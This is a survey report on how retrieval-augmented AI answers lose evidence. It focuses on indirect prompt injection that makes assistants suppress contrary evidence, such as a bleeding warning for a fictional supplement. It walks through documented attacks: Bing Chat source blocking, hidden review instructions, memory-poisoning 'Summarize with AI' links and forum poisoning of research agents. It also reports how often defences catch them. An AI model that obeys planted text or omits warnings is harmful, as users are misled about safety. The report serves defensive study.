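# Citation and completeness checks for AI answers built from retrieved sources

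## How an assistant answers from retrieved sources, and where evidence can be lost

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Google's AI Overviews and many assistants that organisations run over their own files work this way. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, divides the method into a retrieval phase, in which a search system finds relevant documents, and a generation phase, in which the model writes a reply and usually links to the documents it used. The model can draw on material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and the reader can follow the links to check the answer.

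The links cover only what the answer contains. To see why that matters, take a user who asks whether supplement X improves sleep and is safe with blood thinners. (X is fictional, and so are the pages about it.)

### From the question to a cited answer

The simplest systems send the user's own words to a search engine. In newer ones, the model writes the queries, often several at once, a step that Google calls "query fan-out". For supplement X, the model might write one query about sleep trials, another about dosage and another about blood thinners. With OpenAI's web search tool, the model can answer without searching, or it can search, open a page and look for a phrase inside it. Hagen and colleagues call a system "naive" if it retrieves once and then writes, and "active" or "dynamic" if the model can ask for more material along the way.

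Retrieval usually combines two methods. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers (vectors) and scores each passage by the inner product of its vector and the query's, so a passage about "anticoagulants" can match a query about "blood thinners". Both methods are fast but rough, so many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and scores the pair. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a system over all of English Wikipedia. Its search step returns 100 candidates, the reranker scores 50 of them, and the model that writes the answer receives three.

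Those candidates are usually chunks of web pages rather than whole pages. An extractor strips out the menus, scripts and layout, and a second program cuts the remaining text into chunks, which are 1,024 tokens long in the system of Hua and colleagues (a token is a word or a piece of one). This conversion happens before retrieval if the system searches a prebuilt index, and after retrieval if the model opens a live page.

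Next, software combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the selected source text into the prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. The amount of text included from each page varies widely and may be only a few sentences. AWS's search tool returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result. OpenAI lets developers set how much search text reaches the model, and caps the total by default.

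The model then writes the answer token by token, using the prompt and what it learned in training. Nothing in this step ensures that it uses every page.

Adding citations is the last step, though the model does part of it while writing the answer. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends giving each source an identifier in the prompt. The model writes a marker containing that identifier beside the sentence the source supports, and ordinary software turns the markers into links. Google's Gemini interface returns a list that links each segment of the answer to one or more sources. In OpenAI's scheme, at least, the model generates the choice of source as part of the text, so it can cite the wrong source just as it can get a date wrong.

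### Why instructions and sources arrive in one stream

The model receives the assembled prompt as a single sequence of tokens, with source text in the same sequence as the instructions. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces this lack of separation to the first layer of a standard model, which replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. The word "summarise" gets the same vector whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a web page. Developers mark the boundary with special tokens or with a sentence saying that a document follows. But these markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model has to infer from context which passages to obey and which only to process.

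Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine can accept a command and a user's input separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, the article says, because "there is only ever 'next token'", which the model predicts from all the text before it.

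Isolating the model from the source text would defeat the purpose of retrieval, because the retrieved pages are supposed to influence the answer. For example, a dosage figure on a web page must be able to change what the model writes. In current designs, a sentence on that page addressed to the model can change the answer in the same way.

### Terms for checking an answer

A claim is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. "X improves sleep and needs no prescription" contains two claims. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) split model answers into claims of this kind before grading them, and discarded sentences with nothing to check, such as rephrasings of the question.

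A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. OpenAI's citation guide uses the example of an imaginary staff handbook. Its first line allows employees to work remotely up to three days a week, and its second requires a manager's approval for any further days. The first line entails the claim "staff may work from home two days a week" but not "staff may work from home all week". Real passages are often less clear-cut, so Kim and colleagues had annotators use three grades. A passage fully supports a statement if it contains everything needed to infer it directly, partially supports it if the reader must add an assumption or outside knowledge, and otherwise does not support it. Entailment concerns only one claim and the passage offered for it, so an answer that reports the handbook's first line and leaves out the second is still entailed by the first.

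Checking claims by hand takes a lot of work. Eighteen experts working with Kim and colleagues made 80,482 separate judgments for 200 medical questions. Evaluators therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer. Hua and colleagues used a model for a closely related task, quoting the fragments of each source page that supported the known correct answer. Human grading is also imperfect. When a second expert regraded a sample of the statements for factual accuracy, agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

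A fact list contains the facts that a good answer needs. Evaluators often call these facts nuggets, and Kim and colleagues call them must-have statements. Their 1,924 statements, nearly ten per question, came from answers written by experts. Evaluators can use a fact list to grade what an answer leaves out, which they can't do by checking only the claims the answer makes.

### Where evidence disappears

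Some evidence is never retrieved. The model may not have written the right query, or the page may be unavailable to the search. For example, Google's AI features can show a page only if Google has indexed it, Google is allowed to show a snippet of it, and the site is counted as included in those features in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. A search can also miss evidence even when the collection is large. Kim and colleagues searched a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines, and for 31% of questions none of the top sixteen passages was relevant. On average, the sixteen passages together covered 40.7% of the facts needed to answer a question. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026)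 sorts 200 wrong answers from another system by cause, and in 149 of them the initial search found no document with the needed evidence.

Other evidence is in the index but ranks too low to reach the model. Hua and colleagues tracked quoted evidence through their Wikipedia system for 5,883 questions whose source page supported the answer. The evidence reached the model intact for 59.5% of them. For 500 questions, it reached the reranker but was not ranked in the final three. To measure the effect of missing evidence on accuracy, they took 715 questions for which a single stored chunk held all the evidence but the model had not received it, and put that chunk in third place. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%. Using a different chunk from the same page changed accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the gain depended on the passage itself, not just the right page.

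Ranking errors also follow patterns. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one respect at a time, and found that dense retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, early mentions of the subject and exact matches with the query's wording. They then combined these features. In one pair, the first document repeated a video game's name but never named its publisher, while the second named the publisher in the middle of unrelated text. On pairs like this, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The documents were artificial and built to expose this weakness, and the retrievers were tested without a reranker. Still, a short promotional page that repeats a product's name has many of the features these retrievers favored.

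Conversion to text causes a loss that no later step can repair, because the index never contains the missing material. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a model was asked who produced *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*. The extractor had dropped the producers' names from the article's information box, leaving only the row label, and the model named the director instead. Across their sample, extraction lost 1% of the quoted fragments that came from paragraphs, but 16% of table cells and 44% of table captions. Nearly a third of the table cells that survived word for word were in a chunk without the table's main column headings. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two text extractors on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and accuracy was 60.7% with one and 71.6% with the other. Cutting text into chunks can also split the passage that holds the answer, as *A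 Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Drug interactions often appear in tables, so a safety warning is more likely to be lost in conversion than a sentence of praise.

Finally, the model can receive the evidence intact and leave it out of the answer. It can also reach the wrong conclusion despite having the evidence, through faulty reasoning or invention, which caused 42 of the 200 wrong answers in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traces the flow of information inside a model and finds that evidence feeds into correct answers through deeper and more widely distributed paths than into wrong ones. In the medical study, GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages in its prompt and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%. Both are old models by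 now, and an uncited passage may still have been used, since a fact can appear in the answer without a link. But where the supporting passage was in the prompt and GPT-4o did not cite it, the answers covered 58.8% of the needed facts. The same model had covered 63.2% of those facts without any retrieval, so it was leaving out some that it had previously included.

Kim and colleagues say that omissions are hard to recognise because an answer can read well without the missing part. The interface seldom helps readers notice them. In OpenAI's tool, the inline links show only the pages the model cited. The tool can also return a complete list of the pages the model consulted, which is often longer, but a developer has to request it.

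All of these losses are accidental. Most of the studies also use questions with one correct answer, where losing the evidence tends to produce an answer that a grader can mark wrong. The question about Supplement X is different because some of the evidence is favourable and some is not. If the unfavourable evidence is lost, the rest can look like a complete answer.

### The supplement answer

Suppose the search for supplement X goes well and returns five pages:

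1. the maker's own product page;
2. a small trial with a favourable result;
3. a favourable news report;
4. a larger trial that found no benefit;
5. a regulator's warning about bleeding in people who take blood thinners.

All five survive conversion and reach the model in readable form, so the first three kinds of loss do not occur. However, the maker's page also contains text planted for any model that reads it, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

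The assistant makes four claims. It says that X improves sleep, citing the small trial and the news report, and gives the usual dose, citing the maker's page. It also says that side effects are mild, citing the small trial, and that no prescription is needed, citing the maker. It neither mentions nor links to the larger trial or the regulator's warning.

The user is misled even though every sentence in the answer has a source. Each link opens a real page about supplement X, but none leads to the warning about bleeding, which was half of what the user had asked about.

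## How planted text makes an assistant leave out contrary evidence

The text planted on the maker's page may be why the supplement answer left out two sources. But the model might also have dropped them without any such instruction, much as GPT-4o left relevant passages uncited in the medical study by Kim and colleagues. The two causes need different remedies, even though the user would see the same answer.

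### What counts as suppression

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the technique used on the maker's page "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker can influence a model that retrieves web pages by writing on a page it is likely to read, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing adversarial text into the chat. A sentence on the maker's page can affect what the model writes about all five pages.

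Planted text can make an assistant leave out contrary evidence, which is called suppression. Contrary evidence is retrieved or available material that counts against a claim in the answer. The regulator's warning is contrary evidence because the answer says that side effects are mild, but the maker's returns policy would not be, since it doesn't count against anything in the answer.

To test whether planted text causes an omission, one has to run the same question many times with the text and many times without it, then compare how often the evidence is left out, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the assistant mentions the bleeding warning in 18 of 20 answers when the maker's page is clean, and in 3 of 20 when the page contains the planted text, then the planted text accounts for most of the missing warnings. One still can't tell whether any particular answer would have included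 the warning without the planted text.

Greshake and colleagues also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat into denying that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize. This attack inserts a false sentence into the answer, which a reader or a program can compare with the sources. That check doesn't work when an attack makes the assistant leave out evidence, because there is no sentence to compare.

Promotion also adds text, usually praise or a product's name. An answer can call supplement X the best on the market and still report its bleeding risk. Promotion can cause omissions when space is short, because a list limited to two products has to drop one to add another. But a rival product is not evidence against the promoted one, so an omission is suppression only if the omitted material counted against something the answer says.

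Assistants often leave out contrary evidence even when the sources contain no planted text, so a missing warning alone is weak evidence of an attack.

The definition doesn't require the planted text to be an instruction or the model to obey one. Several of the experiments below depend on these points.

### Bing Chat and the New York Times

Greshake and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this attack, which they called "source blocking", on Bing Chat in 2023. The chat ran on GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in Microsoft's browser. The researchers put their instructions in local files to keep them off public pages. One instruction was to give no answers from the New York Times. When they then asked for a summary of US news headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary.

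When the researchers went on to ask Bing Chat about the newspaper directly, it replied that the newspaper was known for spreading misinformation and had lost its credibility. Asked for evidence, it summarised a Wikipedia article on controversies about the newspaper, along with the newspaper's published corrections. In one session it cited an article reporting that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge, which has nothing to do with accuracy. The planted instruction had only specified which source to leave out, so the model produced the criticism of that source, and the citations for it, without being instructed to.

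A link in the list shows that the system found a page, but the summary may contain nothing from it. A reader who looked through the links in this demonstration would have found the New York Times and might reasonably have assumed that its reporting had informed the summary.

Planted text can also affect which evidence the model retrieves later. Greshake and colleagues saw Bing Chat run new searches whose results supported the planted instruction. In a separate demonstration, planted text made the model garble its search queries, so the search returned useless results. The model then sometimes made up an answer and cited an unrelated page. This risk is greatest in systems that retrieve in several rounds. An assistant that reads the maker's page in its first round might not search for blood thinners in its second, and then none of the pages it retrieved would contain the warning.

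The demonstration is thin evidence of how often source blocking works. Greshake and colleagues describe individual sessions and left success rates to later work, because the outcome of an interactive chat depends on what the user asks. They say their instructions often worked on the first attempt. Chance is a poor explanation for the summary's omission of the New York Times, because the replies also attacked the newspaper's credibility. The omission alone could be chance, since a news summary can't cover every outlet.

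### The Guardian's camera page

The next well-known test had a control. In December 2024 the Guardian built a fake website that looked like a product review page for a camera, and asked ChatGPT's search function about the camera. The newspaper tried three versions, which Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* describes:

- On the control page, which had no hidden text, ChatGPT read the reviews and gave a normal assessment.
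- On a page with a hidden instruction to be favourable, the assessment was always entirely positive, even when the visible reviews were negative.
- On a page with hidden praise but no instruction, the assessment was positive again.

heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports the same result for the hidden instruction, and concludes that hidden hints could practically overwrite a page's actual text. The OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, adds that OpenAI knew of the problem and was working on improvements.

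The page with the hidden instruction closely fits the definition of suppression, because the answer left out negative reviews that were on the page and counted against a favourable verdict. Judging by the control, the planted text probably caused the omission. However, neither news account gives the number of runs, and the product tested is now two years old. The test was also easier for the attacker than the supplement case, because the praise, the criticism and the planted text were all on one page. To hide the bleeding warning, text on the maker's page has to change what the assistant reports from a regulator's page. Of these two early demonstrations, only source blocking changed what the assistant reported from another source.

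Planted text doesn't need to contain a command, as the hidden praise shows. Invented reviews can tilt a summary because the model treats them as evidence, and they suppress real criticism if the summary then leaves it out. A filter that looks for commands would miss these reviews.

### How common planted text is

Both demonstrations used pages that the testers had made. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for planted instructions on the public web by searching 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 typical phrases. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories about the subject, and added cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

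The crawl alone yielded 9,676 affected pages, or about eight in every million. These pages came from only 285 hosts, and in about four-fifths of the crawl's instances the site's own operator had planted the text. The true number is higher by an unknown amount, since a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and pages that show planted text only to AI systems. About 87% of all the confirmed instances were invisible to a person viewing the page. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained planted instructions at that time.

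Most of this text has little to do with steering answers. The largest category, with 8,894 instances, is meant to disrupt any system that reads it, typically through instructions to output nonsense. Thousands more instances are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, or to expose automated visitors. Reputation manipulation accounts for 1,521 instances on 139 hosts, including 1,040 promotions of content or products, 542 demands for citation and 502 demands for positive reviews. Some instances are counted in more than one of these groups.

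The researchers have no category for hiding evidence, but two of these groups come close. One is the demand for only positive reviews, which the Guardian tested. In the other, a recurring template on 540 pages of a single host presents the page as the authority on its subject and includes an instruction to trust no other source. A model that followed it could leave out evidence from every other page. Planted text that could suppress evidence is therefore already in use, though the count doesn't show that it has removed evidence from anyone's answer.

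Planted text can also reach an assistant through a prefilled request instead of a web page. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with such a request. Besides the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. Free tools for making the buttons were available online.

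If the request succeeds, the assistant stores the planted text in its memory, where it can influence conversations weeks later. The answer about supplement X could then be skewed even if all five pages about it contained no planted text. Microsoft illustrates this kind of suppression with a hypothetical parent who asks whether an online game is safe for a child. The assistant has stored the game's publisher as an authority, so it omits the unmoderated chat and predatory pricing. Microsoft counted attempts to plant text, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

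### How often it works

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 distinct instructions from their collection, each with its original web page. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then read each response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

Models rarely complied with the planted text. The rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large ones, and 0.6% for both medium-sized and closed commercial models. Across all models, compliance was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, the code behind the page. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8.0%. The researchers attribute the difference between formats to signs in the HTML that a passage is hidden from human readers, which are lost when the page is stripped to text. This is a concern for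 retrieval systems, which commonly strip pages to text before passing them to the model.

The closed models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of trials, but in six cases across the whole experiment, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates don't show how often planted text suppresses contrary evidence. Many of the instructions found on the web tell the model to replace the summary with something else, such as random numbers or a story, so compliance is obvious. A model that follows an instruction to ignore bad reviews still produces a normal-looking summary, and a grader would have to know what was on the page to notice the omission. Such an instruction also conflicts less with the user's request, so it might succeed more often than one that asks for random numbers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

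In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a defence that decides which retrieved pages may reach the model. In a follow-up with 104 cases, they could not confirm any hijacked answers, even with the defence switched off. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether the defence reduces successful attacks.

Planted text works much better when it reads like ordinary advice. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They noticed that these agents keep returning to the same few forum threads and other pages that anyone can edit. The researchers' attack, WARP, adds a short recommendation for a made-up product or business to one of these pages. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

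Researchers tested planted text on three open-source agents, using 176 questions about restaurants, antivirus software, investments and similar subjects. Their software added the text to search results on the way to the agent, so no real page was changed. With about 13 words added to one page's text, the altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, the made-up name it contained appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate of 22% to 37%. When the agents received whole forum threads, with the planted text making up less than 4% of everything retrieved, the name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports whose sources included it.

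WARP's results differ greatly from the compliance rates reported by Khodayari and colleagues, but the two experiments used different tasks and models, and WARP's agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The difference is probably partly because an agent collecting recommendations can add a planted one without abandoning its task.

One of WARP's experiments is close to the supplement example. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks on the forums. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in supplement forums. The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned a compound that does not exist.

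In all of these experiments the researchers checked whether the planted name appeared, but not whether a warning about a real product had disappeared to make room for it. They did compare the altered reports with clean reports on the same question, and found them very similar overall. But a long report that loses one sentence about bleeding would also score as very similar, so the comparison is of little use for detecting suppression. The researchers also didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false recommendations on the live web. About 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research led to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products are probably not equally exposed.

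### Obedience without omission, and omission without obedience

Two experiments from 2026 show that even if a model rarely follows planted instructions, we can't assume it rarely leaves out evidence because of them.

For Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, the testers invented wireless earbuds and wrote a separate review page for each of twelve consumer assistants. Each page had a visible, unattributed complaint that the battery stops holding a charge after about three months, and a hidden instruction to call the earbuds the best available and add a code unique to that page. On June 10 and 11, the testers gave each assistant the link to its page and asked whether there was anything they should know before buying. They used server logs to check which assistants had opened their pages.

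One of the nine assistants, Mistral, followed the hidden instruction and added both the praise and the code. Claude, Grok and Kimi exposed the instruction, and the testers count all three as warning the user.

Eight of the nine readers answered from the page, and all eight reported the battery complaint, four as fact and four with a caution about the evidence. One of them, Mistral, obeyed the planted text and called the earbuds the best available, but it had told the user about the battery a few lines earlier. The ninth reader, Perplexity, said it could not retrieve the page, although its suggested follow-up questions quoted the complaint.

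This apparent progress since the Guardian's test may reflect a difference in the instructions. The Guardian's hidden instruction was to write a favourable review, which is hard to do while reporting bad ones. The one in the earbud test was to add a sentence, which any model can do without removing anything. The earbud instruction was also deliberately crude, and each assistant had only one run, except Perplexity, which had two. The test therefore provides little evidence of how these assistants would handle an instruction not to mention the battery.

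Planted text can also hurt the product it promotes, as *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) shows. Paeng gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. Four documents covered the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng planted promotional instructions in one of them. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of runs with Edifier's earbuds in the top two rose from 17% to 40%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 54% to 8%. When Paeng combined the instructions with exaggerated praise and a much longer document, Opus didn't rank Edifier in the top two in any of 50 runs.

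To test whether the model was merely ignoring the altered document, Paeng replaced it with a review of another brand's product. Opus still put Edifier in the top two in 28% of runs, based on the three unaltered documents. With the altered document present, Edifier never reached the top two, so the planted text also kept the brand from benefiting from the honest pages in the prompt.

Paeng thinks safety training causes the drop by leading the model to treat recommending the brand as unsafe once it has seen the planted text. Paeng inferred this from differences between model families, since the experiment didn't look inside the models. Even within the Claude family, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 26% to 8%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. All of these models have newer successors.

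Paeng calls this effect suppression, but it doesn't quite fit the sense used here, because a brand that drops out of a ranking is not evidence against a claim. It does show that planted text can remove material from an answer without the model obeying it. The removal was also silent, since the model never refused in the Claude runs that Paeng analysed, and other brands took the empty places. Paeng points out that a company could exploit this by planting crude instructions in documents about a competitor. These experiments did not test whether a model would discard a safety warning in the same way, but a test that looked only for obedience would count such a case as a successful defence.

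The studies differ, then, in what their authors counted:

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Did they measure omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, source blocking | Whether a named newspaper appeared in the summary | Yes, in single sessions with no rate |
| The Guardian's test, as told by Search Engine Journal | Whether the assessment was positive despite negative reviews | Yes, but with no published count in the news accounts |
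| Khodayari and colleagues | Planted text on the web, and whether models followed it | No, prevalence and obedience |
| Microsoft | Requests aimed at assistants' memory | No, attempts only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a made-up name appeared or its page was cited | No, promotion |
| Search Engine World | Obedience, and whether a complaint survived | Yes, and all eight answers drawn from the page kept it |
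| Paeng | Whether a brand appeared in the top two | Yes, but of a brand and not of contrary evidence |

None of these studies reports how often planted text on one page makes an assistant leave out contrary evidence from another, as happened when the user asked about supplement X.

### A safety limit in the footer

The most careful counts of missing evidence come from a case with no planted instruction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examines what happens when a user uploads an office document. The assistant usually reads text that a converter has extracted from the file, and some converters extract only the main body. Li wrote an equipment manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Anyone who opens the manual in Word can see this limit, but it is missing from the model's input when the converter extracts only the body text.

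In October 2026 Li gave the manual to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. The chat assistants had to summarise it, and the agents received similar everyday tasks. The limit went missing in 46 of the 80 trials:

| System | Trials in which the limit was missing, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 |
| Claude | 6 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 |
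| Codex | 10 |
| Claude Code | 0 |
| Antigravity | 10 |

Claude's chat assistant lost the limit in six trials and Claude Code lost it in none, because they use different software to read the file. To confirm the cause, Li gave three current models the converted text directly and asked about the maximum pressure. In all ten trials, every model said that the manual didn't state one. When Li moved the limit into the body of the manual and converted it again, every model answered 80 psi, so the models had reasoned correctly from the text they received.

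Is this suppression? The definition has two parts, and the footer tests both.

The 80 psi limit in the footer is contrary evidence only if it contradicts something in the answer. Leaving it out of a summary that never mentions pressure just makes the summary incomplete. But the limit directly contradicts an answer that the manual gives no maximum.

The second part requires planted text to be the cause, and there is none here because Li's manual contains no instruction and no false statement. The converter dropped the footer before the model read anything, so this is ordinary omission. That holds even if someone put the limit in the footer on purpose, knowing that converters would miss it.

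That last step may seem too lenient. Li presents the footer as an attack, and an attacker who hides a safety limit this way wants the same thing as the maker of supplement X. The user is just as badly informed in either case.

There are two reasons to keep the line where it is. First, the file usually doesn't reveal the motive. Li found text in the footers of 56% of 1,000 real Word documents from public collections, and in the headers of 24%. An honest engineer's manual and an attacker's could be identical. Second, the cause determines what will help. Searching Li's manual for planted text finds nothing, and deleting text from it wouldn't bring the limit back. A converter that reads footers solves the problem, regardless of who wrote the file or why.

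The two causes can occur together. Suppose the regulator's warning about supplement X is a Word file that mentions blood thinners only in a footnote, and the assistant's converter drops footnotes. The maker's page still carries its planted text. The answer omits the bleeding risk, and an investigator who finds the planted text might well stop looking for other causes. But the answer would still omit the risk if the planted text were removed, because the warning never reached the model.

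## What can be done before the answer is written

The maker of supplement X could try to keep the larger trial out of the answer in two ways. It could add an instruction to its page for the model to ignore the trial, or it could add a claim that the journal has retracted it.

Software can delete the maker's instruction to the assistant with little risk, because the maker shouldn't be directing the assistant. Deleting the maker's claim that a trial was retracted is riskier. Journals do retract trials, and an assistant that ignored every retraction notice would keep citing discredited studies. A false notice on the maker's page can match a true one word for word, so telling them apart requires checking the journal's own record.

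### Who has the authority to settle a question

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) defines an injection as any text, however worded, that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine.

The main example is a refund. A user asks an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and names the marketplace's order record as the basis for the amount. The authorised refund in the record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives it as $1,074.99. The buyer's text is an injection whether the buyer demands the larger sum, cites an invented refund policy or simply states that the larger sum is the authorised total. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false story about the damage would instead be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that reason. Catching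 misinformation ordinarily takes independent evidence.

The maker of supplement X has authority over its prices and returns policy, but not over whether a journal retracted someone else's trial. The false retraction notice is therefore an injection, even though it contains no command. If the maker misstates how much of an ingredient it puts in each capsule, that is closer to misinformation, and the assistant would need a laboratory test to detect the error.

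The definition is harder to apply to open questions. Every request in the Amazon benchmark names the source that settles the decision, but someone who asks whether a supplement improves sleep names no source. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that authority can also follow from a source's role, but then the system has to infer it. Most web pages, including the news report about the small trial, discuss matters that their publishers have no authority to decide. A filter that removed every such claim would remove most journalism. The definition therefore suits web search less well than a company's internal assistant, whose owner can rank the sources in advance.

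A filter that looks for instructions or false claims will miss manipulation that contains neither. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who rewrites a page to suit the citation habits of AI search engines, for instance by adding statistics and authoritative phrasing, without changing the facts. When one of ten candidate pages had been rewritten this way, an average of 50% of answers from five models used it as a supporting source. Some of those answers would have cited the original page too, so the figure overstates the effect of the rewriting.

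### How much detection catches

Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases set in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. Within each case they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome fixed, and varied the reason that the planted text gave. In the refund case, text aimed at the agent's objective asks for the larger refund. Text aimed at how the agent reads an observation says that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance. Text aimed at its picture of the current state says that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Three other types invent a rule, a consequence or a limit on what the system can do. Five models each faced 1,433 attacks under every defence:

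| Defence | Objective | Reading of observations | Current state | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| Detect and remove planted text | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Mark source text as untrusted | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Repeat the user's request after each source | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| Tool policy | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 15.4% |

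The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five models.

Detection and removal worked best on text that sounds like an instruction. In the runs examined in detail, this defence removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those on observations or the current state. The attacks on observations and state that it missed worked about as often as they did with no defence.

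The tool policy limits which tools an agent may call and what values it may pass to them. It barely helped, because a wrong refund uses the same tool as a correct one. A stricter defence, which accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, held successful attacks to 1.3%, but the agents completed 13% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95% with no defence.

All of this concerns agents' actions, such as paying a refund or granting access. Applying it to written answers is an inference, but it seems reasonable because the false retraction notice is an attack on the current state, and a statement that the larger trial tested the wrong dose would be an attack on how to read an observation. If the pattern carries over, a filter would usually catch the order to ignore the trial and often miss the notice.

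Written answers could fare even worse. When two of the models resisted an attack, they pointed to the authority named in the user's request about 99% of the time. A user who asks about supplement X names no such authority.

### Withholding suspect pages

SearchInject, the defence built by Zhou and colleagues, takes the 100 highest-ranked pages for a query and gives each a risk score. The score depends on the page's relevance, signs of search spam such as repeated terms, and how much its wording resembles an instruction. The software then moves down the ranking, skipping pages that score above a threshold, until it has ten. The researchers set the threshold so that it withheld at most 0.5% of clean pages in a separate dataset.

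A test of the filter used 300 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts, with planted pages built in four ways. With BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, the planted page reached the model in 16% of cases, down from 94% without the filter. Results were similar with two other search methods. The filter withheld about 0.6% of clean pages, slightly more than intended.

These figures measure only which pages reached the model, not whether the filter prevented hijacks, because the follow-up confirmed no hijacks even without it. The filter's training data also included all four kinds of planted page, and no attacker tried to adapt to the filter. It was weakest against instructions phrased like ordinary questions, and in one such category half of the planted pages still got through.

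The 0.6% loss is an average, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it could hide repeated withholding of a single publisher. For supplement X, the main concern is losing the regulator's pages. Safety warnings consist largely of instructions to patients, such as to stop taking a product or ask a doctor about it, and a detector that scores wording might mistake these for instructions to the AI. The clean pages in the experiment were scientific abstracts, which rarely contain instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about this risk.

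Withholding a page also removes any accurate information on it. Without the maker's page, the assistant loses its source for the usual dose. Removing only the planted passage would keep the dose but might also cut legitimate text. The detection defence in the Amazon benchmark altered a legitimate result in 1% to 5% of the runs examined.

A gentler option is to push suspect pages down the ranking. Li and colleagues trained a reranker to prefer the original version of a page to the rewritten one. With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, use of the manipulated page fell from 45% to 10%, and use of the honest pages went up. The training set had only 36 examples, and the reranker works only on the kind of manipulation it was trained on or something close to it. Each example also gave it a clear target by pairing a rewritten page with its original, which a search engine rarely has.

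### Marking source text as untrusted

The easiest measure is to put markers around the retrieved text so that the model treats it as data. In the Amazon benchmark, the markers lowered the success rate of attacks from 17.0% to 15.6%, but did not reduce it for attacks on the current state.

Marking tells the model to treat the text as evidence and not as orders, so it shouldn't be expected to stop a false retraction notice, which works by being treated as evidence. Marking may even have backfired in one set of runs, where GLM-5 followed 7% of the planted texts about observations when undefended and 19% when the developers marked them.

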